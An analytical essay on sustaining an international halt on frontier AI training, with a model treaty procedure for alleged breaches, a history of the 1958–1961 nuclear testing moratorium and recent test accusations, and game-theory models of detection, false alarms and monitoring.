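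A's response should lapse unless A keeps justifying it. Under an automatic result like the snapback's, A's notice would release every party from the halt after 30 days, so a single false alarm could end the halt.

### A model procedure for a halt

A treaty between A, B and other states could include the following rules. The reply deadlines come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

> 1. A Party that believes another Party is breaching this Agreement notifies all Parties. It names the site or model, the rule it believes was broken and the response it proposes.
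>
> 2. The notifying Party attaches an annex of evidence. It may show secret evidence only to three experts whom the Parties chose in advance. It may not later justify its response with evidence that it had at the time and left out.
>
> 3. On receiving the notice, the accused Party stops training at the named site, stops running the suspected model and preserves its records. The notifying Party idles an equal amount of its own computing capacity.
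>
> 4. The accused Party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and replies with evidence within five days. The experts publish a non-binding opinion within ten days of the notice.
>
> 5. The pause ends after 14 days. The notifying Party may renew it once, for 14 days, if it answers the reply and adds new evidence.
>
> 6. The notifying Party may suspend its own obligations only after answering the reply and the experts, or immediately if the accused Party refuses to pause. The suspension expires after 60 days unless the notifying Party gives a new notice with current evidence.

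A still makes the final decision, since neither B nor the experts can stop it from suspending the halt. But A must hear an answer first, and it can use a milder response, a pause, while it waits. A wrongful pause does far less harm than wrongfully ending the halt, so weaker evidence can justify it. If the pause reduces the harm from a false alarm to a tenth and works equally well against a real breach, the 10% threshold in the earlier example of false alarms and missed breaches falls to about 1%.

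Such a low threshold would produce many mistaken notices, and A could also send notices just to slow B's lawful work. Rule 3 therefore makes A bear a similar loss. This would do little to deter A if it has many more chips than B, so the treaty might also limit how many notices a state can send in a year.

### Can it work at the speed of AI training?

The pause has to begin when A gives notice, because even five days is too long to let the run continue while B prepares its reply. On the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia's H100, a site with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, 17 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. A must also be able to see that B has stopped, for example through inspectors or the site's electricity use. If A learns of the run only after B has copied the finished model to another site, pausing the named site achieves little.

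### What if the evidence is secret?

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty shows how secrecy can defeat consultation. The United States first raised its concern about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or describe the alleged violation until November 2018. Podvig and Woolf believe that the American evidence was convincing. But the United States shared it with some allies and never with Russia, so Russia could deny the charge and complain that it had seen no proof. The treaty's commission did not formally meet on the issue until late 2016.

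A secret training run would resemble that missile more than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites and visitors could see. The three experts are a partial solution, because A could show them an intercepted message without revealing to B how A got it. But B would then have to answer a case it had not fully seen. If A refused to trust foreigners with its best source, it would have to rely on weaker evidence or break the procedure.

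Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging the reasons states give. Still, the American commissioner told the Senate committee in 1979 that it had contributed substantially to the Standing Consultative Commission's success because it allowed candid exchanges. Under the model procedure, all parties receive the notice and the experts' opinion but not the most sensitive evidence.

### Can A invent its reasons afterward?

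The evidence annex makes it harder for A to act first and find a justification later. For material too sensitive even for the experts, A could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that will no longer match if anyone changes the file. If A released the file years later, a court could confirm that A had it on the day of the notice, but not that its contents were true.

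A could still decide to resume training for commercial reasons and then look for evidence against B before giving notice. No procedure can rule this out, but an accusation that serves A's interests may also be correct. The Reagan administration publicized the Krasnoyarsk radar violation shortly after announcing a missile defense program that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The accusation helped the administration answer the program's critics, but the radar did violate the treaty. The experts would do better to examine A's evidence than to guess at its motives.

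A dishonest government would have an easier option if the treaty also had an exit clause like the NPT's, which requires no evidence. The drafters could require the same annex and reply for a withdrawal based on an alleged breach, but A could then cite some other event.

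## Why did the nuclear testing halt of 1958–1961 end?

The halt ended because Soviet leaders decided in the summer of 1961 that they would gain more from testing than from continuing the halt, and breaking their promise did them little harm. Until then, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had gone nearly three years without a nuclear test explosion. They had no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed procedure for complaints, so each government decided for itself whether the others were complying and when it was free to resume testing.

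### How three governments stopped

The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests on its own, which put pressure on Washington to follow.

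President Dwight D. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to halt testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe thought a ban would protect the American lead, because it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year.

That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. They did not make clear who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

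On 22 August, the day after the experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin, unless the Soviet Union resumed. All three countries hurried to complete tests before that date.

The Soviet Union missed the deadline and tested again on 1 and 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that the Soviet tests freed the United States from "any obligation under its offer". The United States would nevertheless continue its halt "for the time being" and reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop too. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. Eisenhower had determined that the condition for leaving was met but chose not to leave, whereas a rule that released every party automatically would have ended the halt in its first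 week.

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts to 31 December. The Soviet Union answered that it would not resume testing until another country did. TIME pointed out that this left the United States to take the blame for going first or let the halt continue. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the American commitment would expire in two days. The United States considered itself "free to resume" and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. The halt lasted another 20 months on these terms.

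### What each side could detect

The three governments never built the 170 control posts, so each relied on its own instruments and intelligence. These worked well for atmospheric explosions. The Atomic Energy Commission announced the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days.

Small underground explosions were much harder to identify because their seismic waves resemble those of small earthquakes. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records Secretary of State Christian Herter recalling that the experts in Geneva had to judge their system's underground performance largely from a single explosion. Hardtack II, a series of American underground tests in October 1958, supplied more data. From it, Air Force analysts concluded that the experts had greatly underestimated both the difficulty of telling earthquakes from explosions and the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet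 Union.

The United States presented this finding in Geneva in January 1959. The Soviet delegation called it a diversion and insisted on the experts' report. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the reversal would look to the Soviets like a breach of faith. The Soviets were right to challenge the numbers, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the error took several years to find. Meanwhile, the United States had demanded stricter inspection, partly because of the overestimate.

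Another worry was that a state could hide its tests. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. This method is now called decoupling. Teller had an interest in making this argument, because Livermore wanted to keep testing small weapons, but the physics was sound. In December 1959, after technical talks with the Soviets, the physicist Harold Brown reported that foolproof detection was impossible and recommended that the United States resume testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

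American intelligence therefore could not rule out secret Soviet tests, and still considered them possible in September 1961, after the halt had ended. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 contains none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961, so the suspicion was probably mistaken, though nobody could have shown that at the time.

### What counted as a test?

Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 also announced that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experimentation". In January 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly began hydronuclear experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress a bomb core that contains just enough nuclear material to start a chain reaction but too little to release much energy. The experiments were meant to show whether a bomb would produce a nuclear explosion if its explosives went off by accident.

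Los Alamos had carried out 35 of these experiments by August 1961. The largest had a nuclear yield of less than half a pound of TNT. The US government did not regard them as weapons tests, and no foreign seismometer could have detected them.

A Soviet official who had learned of the experiments could reasonably have called them a violation. An American could have replied that the halt applied to nuclear weapon explosions, not to safety research. Each of the three governments had declared a halt in its own words, so they had no common definition to settle the argument.

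### The French tests

France had not promised to stop testing. On 13 February 1960 it exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert, and it had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union argued that France, as an ally of the United States and Britain, was gaining knowledge for the whole Western alliance while the Soviet Union refrained from testing. Soviet diplomats warned in the spring of 1961 that further French tests could force their country to resume, and the Soviet government cited France again when it did.

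The French tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause. The argument had some force, because allies can share data, but France was mostly repeating what the United States had learned in its own first tests, and the latest French explosion was four months before the Soviet announcement. The tests made a good excuse because Khrushchev's pledge did not make clear whether a country outside the negotiations counted as a Western power that had tested first.

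### The decision to resume

A treaty had seemed close in the spring of 1960. Negotiators agreed on a plan to ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would suspend under a further moratorium. The powers' leaders still had to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections, possibly at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

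By the summer of 1961, John F. Kennedy had succeeded Eisenhower, and the two sides were in a crisis over the status of West Berlin. At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union would resume testing. American officials already knew from intelligence that the announcement was coming, and the White House replied about two hours later (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The first Soviet test followed on 1 September.

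In an estimate dated 7 September, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet military had increasingly strong technical reasons to test, most urgently to work on missile defenses. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, they had to decide whether to resume first themselves.

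The dispute over Berlin then gave Soviet leaders a political reason to resume testing. They had displayed new aircraft, halted troop reductions and increased the defense budget without changing the Western position, and nuclear tests were a more forceful show of strength. In the analysts' view, Soviet leaders decided to resume in late July, after preparing test sites for "many months" in case they needed them. They may have announced the decision on 30 August because a conference of non-aligned countries was about to open in Belgrade. They probably expected the conference to oppose new tests and wanted to act first.

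The estimate does not mention the French tests. It inferred motives from outside, only a week after the first explosion, but it correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would detonate a very large thermonuclear weapon. The bomb exploded on 30 October had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The United States and Britain appealed to the Soviet Union to stop testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

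### Which explanation fits best?

Military pressure was necessary to end the halt, but it was not enough on its own. American generals and weapons laboratories also pressed for new tests throughout the halt, and two presidents resisted them. Khrushchev had resisted similar pressure until the Berlin crisis made a show of strength more useful to him than a reputation for restraint.

Preparation let Soviet leaders act at once on their wish to test, though it did not create that wish. They could announce the decision and explode a bomb two days later, during the Berlin crisis. Without months of work at the test sites, the tests would have come too late to serve as a threat that summer.

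The lack of a treaty made the halt easier to leave. Khrushchev abandoned a public pledge, but he broke no treaty and gave no notice. A treaty with an exit clause like the one in the 1963 agreement would have required three months' notice, so if the Soviet Union had given notice in late July, it could have tested lawfully in late October. A treaty might therefore have allowed more time for talks, but it would not have kept an unwilling government in the halt.

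Inspection would have made the least direct difference, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. But the lack of inspection fueled American suspicion, and the dispute over inspection was a major reason there was no treaty.

### Why did the 1963 treaty leave out underground tests?

Governments could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space without entering another country. The United States believed it could not reliably identify small underground tests unless inspectors visited the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow.

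| Period | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | About 20 | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | About 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven visits would have given a 7% chance of reaching any one secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. Satellites and other intelligence could have guided the choice and raised both chances. Even then, the difference of four visits looks small compared with the risk of an unlimited arms race. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

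Each side cared about more than the chance of detecting a test. Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would be spies, and later wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union. Kennedy would consider six visits or even five, but only if the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work, which they had not done. He also needed the Senate to approve the treaty, and opposition from the military leadership could have defeated it there.

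The three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963. It bans tests that others can detect from a distance but allows underground tests. The superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new weapons. China and France never signed. China tested in the atmosphere from 1964 to 1980, and France did so until the mid-1970s.

### The dispute since October 2025

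The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but it has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations are operating, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The nuclear powers therefore still rely on voluntary halts, as they did in 1958.

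On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order's meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and some people took the order to be about missiles.

In February 2026 the United States accused Russia of secretly conducting hydronuclear experiments and China of secretly setting off a decoupled nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). A US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 that did not look like an earthquake or mining.

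Independent experts could not confirm this. The CTBT's monitoring system recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026), who heads the treaty's organization, said that the system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but that these events were far smaller and the data could not show what caused them. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, placed both events more than 100 km from the northern edge of the test site. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce a similar pattern when the data come mainly from one station (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

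China called the charge a pretext for new American tests. Its ambassador in Vienna argued that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). The lack of a detection does not rule out a test, because the system could easily miss a small decoupled explosion. According to a 2012 study that Liang cites, decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes might then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

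What counts as a test is also in question again. The United States interprets the CTBT as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). That standard would forbid the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961.

The United States has not settled on a response to its own accusation. Yeaw argued that the country would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it alone refrained from tests with any nuclear yield (The Washington Times (2026)). In March the State Department's head of arms control said the government was "still assessing" (Salem (2026), in *State Department arms control head*). On 30 September the government set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (NNSA (2026)). Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other countries to follow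 if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up. The United States has already carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it has less to learn than its rivals. In 1958 Bethe's panel made a similar case for a ban.

Visits could partly replace the missing inspections. In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that the talks also covered test sites but were informal and preliminary. No state was openly violating the ban in October. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organizations in Vienna, warned that Russia would respond if the United States or others resumed testing. The same month, the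 Russian news agency Sputnik reported that Floyd had warned of a "domino effect" that could get out of control.

### The same gaps in an AI halt

A halt on training frontier AI could leave as much undefined as the testing halt did. Suppose B runs hundreds of small experiments, each far below the compute limit, to find a more efficient way to train. B might sincerely consider this permitted research, as the US government considered its hydronuclear experiments, while A might consider it preparation for a forbidden model. Small experiments may also matter more in AI than in nuclear testing, because a better method reduces the compute needed for the next large run. A and B would have to list the experiments they allow and revise the list as methods change.

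They would also have to decide what happens if a third state, C, keeps training. If B promises to stop only until somebody else trains a large model, C could free B from its promise even if C's model is years behind. A narrower condition would release A and B only if C trains a model more capable than any they already have. If C is A's ally, B will also worry that A is learning from C's work. A could promise not to use C's models or research, but B would have trouble checking.

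Readiness is harder to limit, because A and B would want to keep their chips for ordinary work and to be able to answer a breach. Soviet leaders needed months to prepare their test sites, whereas a site with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues within hours. If B alone had kept its data, software and staff ready for a large run, it could gain a lead before A caught up. If both were ready, neither would gain much from a surprise restart, but either could end the halt on the day a crisis broke out. A and B could slow a restart by disconnecting the fast links between large groups of chips and having inspectors seal the equipment. A government that wanted to resume would then have to break the seals and spend weeks rebuilding in view of the other side.

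## When can a halt hold without a judge or an enforcer?

A halt can hold without a judge or an enforcer if each state expects to lose more from the halt's collapse than it could gain by cheating. The nuclear testing halt lasted until Soviet leaders decided they would gain more by testing. An AI halt might be more or less durable, depending mainly on how quickly A and B could detect cheating and whether a cheater could win outright before the other responded.

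### Agreements without an outside enforcer

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one in which each party decides alone whether to continue. A party stops if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Telser applied the theory to a buyer and a seller, who keep trading only while prices make it worthwhile for both.

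*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) adds that the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and that their only remedy is to end the agreement. No third party decides whether a violation was deliberate or accidental. The theory therefore assumes auto-interpretation. If A wrongly concludes that B has cheated, the agreement ends just as it would after a real breach.

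The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to treaties on shared resources in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett (1994)). Under Barrett's test, a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *The economics of international agreements*, Barrett's report for the UN's food agency, the FAO, includes an example with ten identical countries, each of which pays for its own pollution cuts while all share the benefits.

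Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800. If two countries sign one, they earn 4,000 each, while each outsider earns 4,600 without doing anything extra. A third country loses nothing by joining, because each of three members also earns 4,600. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. A three-member treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, although full cooperation would produce 200,000.

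A third state, C, might stay out of an AI halt for similar reasons. If A and B stop training, C faces less danger from their models and has time to catch up. A and B could change C's choice by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions against outsiders can make every country prefer to join, provided enough others do. Barrett also finds that small groups can sustain much more valuable agreements than large ones. This finding favors an AI halt because few states can train frontier models.

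Barrett's test assumes that when one member leaves, the rest continue with less ambitious cuts. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement*, Chander and Tulkens (2005) are skeptical of this approach and contrast it with tests that consider whole coalitions. The assumption fits an AI halt poorly because if A left, B would be very unlikely to keep halting alone, and A would lose the entire benefit of the agreement.

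### A repeated game between A and B

Suppose A and B each choose in every period whether to restrain themselves or train. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restrains itself | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A trains | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they choose only once, A does better to train whatever B does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if B halts and 1 rather than 0 if B trains. The same is true of B, so both train and get 1, although both would get 3 if they halted. This is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

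Repetition can change the outcome, because a state that cheats today can lose the halt tomorrow. Suppose each state responds to any breach it observes by racing forever. Let $d$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. This weight is low if the government is impatient, expects to lose office, or thinks something else will soon end the halt anyway.

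A state that keeps to the halt receives 3 in every period, which is worth $3/(1-d)$ in total. A state that cheats receives 5 once and then 1 in every later period. Keeping to the halt is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-d} \ge 5 + \frac{d}{1-d}, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

The numerator of the last fraction is what a state gains by cheating for one period. The denominator is the difference between the payoffs from cheating alone and from racing, so the worse the race is, the easier the halt is to sustain. If racing were worth −5 instead of 1, a weight of 0.2 would be enough. Barrett's FAO report gives the same formula for environmental agreements.

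Meeting the condition makes a halt possible but does not guarantee one. If A and B each expect the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone, however patient it is.

A known end date also makes a halt harder to sustain. In the last period there is no future cooperation to lose, so both states train. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by training in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. Real governments may not reason so strictly, but a halt that is certain to expire on a fixed date gives each of them a reason to start early. Finke's version, in which the parties can extend the halt, weakens that incentive as long as an extension seems likely.

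### When cheating goes unseen

So far, A has noticed B's cheating after one period. If it takes $k$ periods, B receives 5 in each of them before the race begins. The condition becomes

$$3 \ge 5 - 4d^k, \quad\text{or}\quad d^k \ge 0.5.$$

The government must therefore care at least half as much about the time when A will catch it as it does about the present.

| Periods before A notices | Smallest weight on the next period |
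|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

If each period lasts three months, a year's delay in detecting cheating raises the required weight from 0.50 to 0.84. A government that puts a weight of 0.9 on the next month would keep to the halt if A could detect cheating within six months, but not if detection took seven.

### When A or B raises a false alarm

Now suppose A can notice real cheating after one period again, but in each period there is a probability $f$ that one state wrongly accuses the other and ends the halt. Let $X$ be the extra value of being in the halt instead of a permanent race. Mutual restraint pays 2 more than racing in the current period, and the halt survives to the next with probability $1-f$, so

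$$X = 2 + d(1-f)X = \frac{2}{1-d(1-f)}.$$

Cheating yields 4 more than racing, but only once. The halt therefore holds if $X$ is at least 4, which requires $d(1-f)$ to be at least 0.5.

False alarms make cheating only slightly more attractive. If the chance of a false alarm in each period, $f$, is 5%, the required weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53. But even if neither state cheats, a false alarm then ends the halt after $1/f$ periods on average, which is 20 periods, or five years if each period is three months.

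A can usually notice cheating sooner if it acts on weaker evidence, but it will also make more false accusations. Suppose a strict standard of proof takes four periods to catch a cheater and produces a false alarm in 1% of periods, while a loose standard takes one period and produces a false alarm in 10%. The strict standard can deter only a government whose weight is at least about 0.85, and the halt lasts 25 years on average. The loose standard requires a weight of only 0.56, but the halt lasts two and a half years on average. If either government's weight is 0.7, only the loose standard can deter it.

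### When one period of cheating can win for good

Racing forever does not punish a state that has already won the race. Advocates of racing expect advanced AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining this as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

Suppose one period of cheating gives B permanent dominance with probability $w$, and that dominance is worth 5 in every later period. Otherwise A notices and the race begins. B keeps to the halt if

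$$3 \ge 5(1-d) + d\,[5w + (1-w)], \quad\text{or}\quad d(1-w) \ge 0.5.$$

Because $d$ is always below 1, the halt cannot hold once $w$ reaches 0.5, however patient governments are. Patience can even weaken the halt, since a patient government also values dominance that lasts for decades.

Slow detection makes this much worse. If B has a chance to win in each of the $k$ periods before A notices, the condition becomes $[d(1-w)]^k \ge 0.5$. With a delay of four periods, a 16% chance of winning in each period rules out any halt.

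### Forgiving a breach

If A threatens to race forever after a breach, a single false alarm would end the halt permanently. The threat is also hard to believe because, as Barrett points out, both states would do better after a breach to renegotiate and resume cooperating. If B expects A to relent, the threat will not deter B.

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled temporary punishment in a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price could mean that somebody has cheated or that demand is weak. Either way, it starts a price war of fixed length, after which the cartel resumes. Nobody cheats, because the threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable, but weak demand still sets off price wars.

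The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to agreements between states, including those on arms control. A punishment should be severe enough to deter ordinary cheating but limited enough for the agreement to survive a mistake.

Suppose A and B race for $n$ periods after a breach and then return to the halt. With detection after one period and no chance of dominance, cheating gains B 2 now and costs it 2 in each period of punishment. It fails to pay if

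$$d + d^2 + \dots + d^n \ge 1.$$

One period of punishment is never enough, since $d$ is below 1. Two periods are enough if $d$ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54, close to the 0.50 that permanent punishment requires. If each period has a 5% chance of a false alarm, three periods of punishment require a $d$ of at least 0.58. A and B are then in the halt about 87% of the time, whereas permanent punishment would end it for good after an average of 20 periods.

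Temporary punishment deters less when detection is slow. If B can cheat for four periods before A notices, the punishment must last longer than four periods. Five periods would deter only a government with a weight of at least about 0.95, and ten would require at least 0.87. The possibility of dominance is a bigger problem. Even if A detects cheating after one period, three periods of punishment can't sustain a halt once the chance of winning exceeds about 16%, whereas permanent punishment works up to 50%. Three periods of racing might also produce the model that the halt was meant to prevent.

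Another kind of punishment avoids a race and gives A a reason to carry it out. After a breach, B would stay stopped for one period while A trained, giving B 0 and A 5. This deters B if it values the next period at least two thirds as much as the current one, because 3 now and 3 next period are then worth at least as much as 5 now and 0 next period. Instead of letting A train, a treaty could require B to give A chips or money. But a punishment that benefits A also gives it a reason to invent a breach.

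### Monitoring that exposes a state to attack

Faster and more accurate detection helps in every version of the game, but rivals often refuse monitoring. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the access A needs to check whether B is complying can also show A how to attack B.

In their model, B can secretly try to arm, and A can respond with force, sanctions or an arms build-up. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that B's effort succeeds in one period, and $\tau$ the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let $S$ be the total value that a deal saves the two states, $G$ what B gains by becoming newly armed instead of suffering the punishment, and $c$ the cost of trying. In slightly simplified notation, a deal can deter B if

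$$d\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge d\lambda G - c.$$

The left side is the most B can expect to lose when A discovers its effort, either by detecting it or because B succeeds. The right side is what B expects to gain by trying. The faster B can arm and the more this would change the balance of power, the better A's monitoring must be.

Sometimes A can monitor B well enough with its own satellites and spies, without B giving it any access. Otherwise B must accept inspectors or hand over records. This monitoring must reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much about B's forces and weaknesses that A would do better to attack or build up its own arms. If A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow, no deal is possible.

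Coe and Vaynman find that when monitoring reveals nothing useful to an attacker, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, state A would see state B start to arm and would respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Neither state would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

This is compatible with the finding that no halt can hold once $w$ reaches 0.5, because the two models treat time differently. In the repeated game, B trains for a whole period before A responds. If A could detect the run as it began and respond at once, B would have almost no chance to win unopposed. Whether a halt can hold therefore depends on the chance that B wins before A can respond, which better monitoring can reduce. A must also be able to respond as quickly as it could have without the halt. If A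 had dismantled its clusters and let its engineers go, B would have a head start that it wouldn't have had in an open race.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between transparency and security in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The history supports their claim that the conflict is common, but it can't show how many agreements would have succeeded without it. In their main model, A's monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm.

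Domestic politics can affect how much monitoring rivals accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to adopt lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception try intensive verification. If so, a change of government might lead A and B to turn an informal parallel halt into a treaty.

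### Applying the argument to AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would provide warning but not halt development. A halt would need at least as much monitoring, and each state would have to give up more.

Data centers are easier to monitor than many weapons because they are large, consume a lot of power and depend on specialized chips. But the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, state A might ask for state B's chip inventory, network traffic and machine usage records. A could also learn from this data how fast B can gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military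 work. Because A could store the data and analyze it later with better AI, B also has to consider what future systems might infer from it.

In Daley's view, these problems reinforce one another. B fears spying and restricts access, which leaves A less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement within A use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which makes B more worried about spying. A better monitoring tool can make agreement harder, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data. This is plausible, but Daley has no example of it happening with AI.

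Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that B can check exactly what A collected, kept and passed on. Cryptography can help, since a chip could in principle prove that B used it within the rules without revealing what B trained. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole country against a hostile government. Daley also wants detection to come before B has trained and copied the model, since any later is too late. In the repeated game, $k$ must therefore be shorter than a training run.

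### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

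A prisoner's dilemma doesn't by itself rule out a lasting halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, model the case for it as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a single-round dilemma, in which the United States and China both choose sabotage although cooperation would bring the most growth. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game is repeated, however, a halt can hold at a weight on future payoffs of $(4-3)/(4-2)$, which is again 0.5.

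A halt is harder to sustain when cheating could bring permanent dominance, because each state must separately find the halt worth keeping. Suppose A leads and cheating for one period would give it a 60% chance of winning for good, but would give B only a 10% chance. B would keep to the halt at a weight of 0.56, but A would not at any weight. Daley similarly concludes, without the arithmetic, that a leader that expects a lasting monopoly has no incentive to accept monitoring. Mutual restraint would then be better for the world and for B, but not rational for A.

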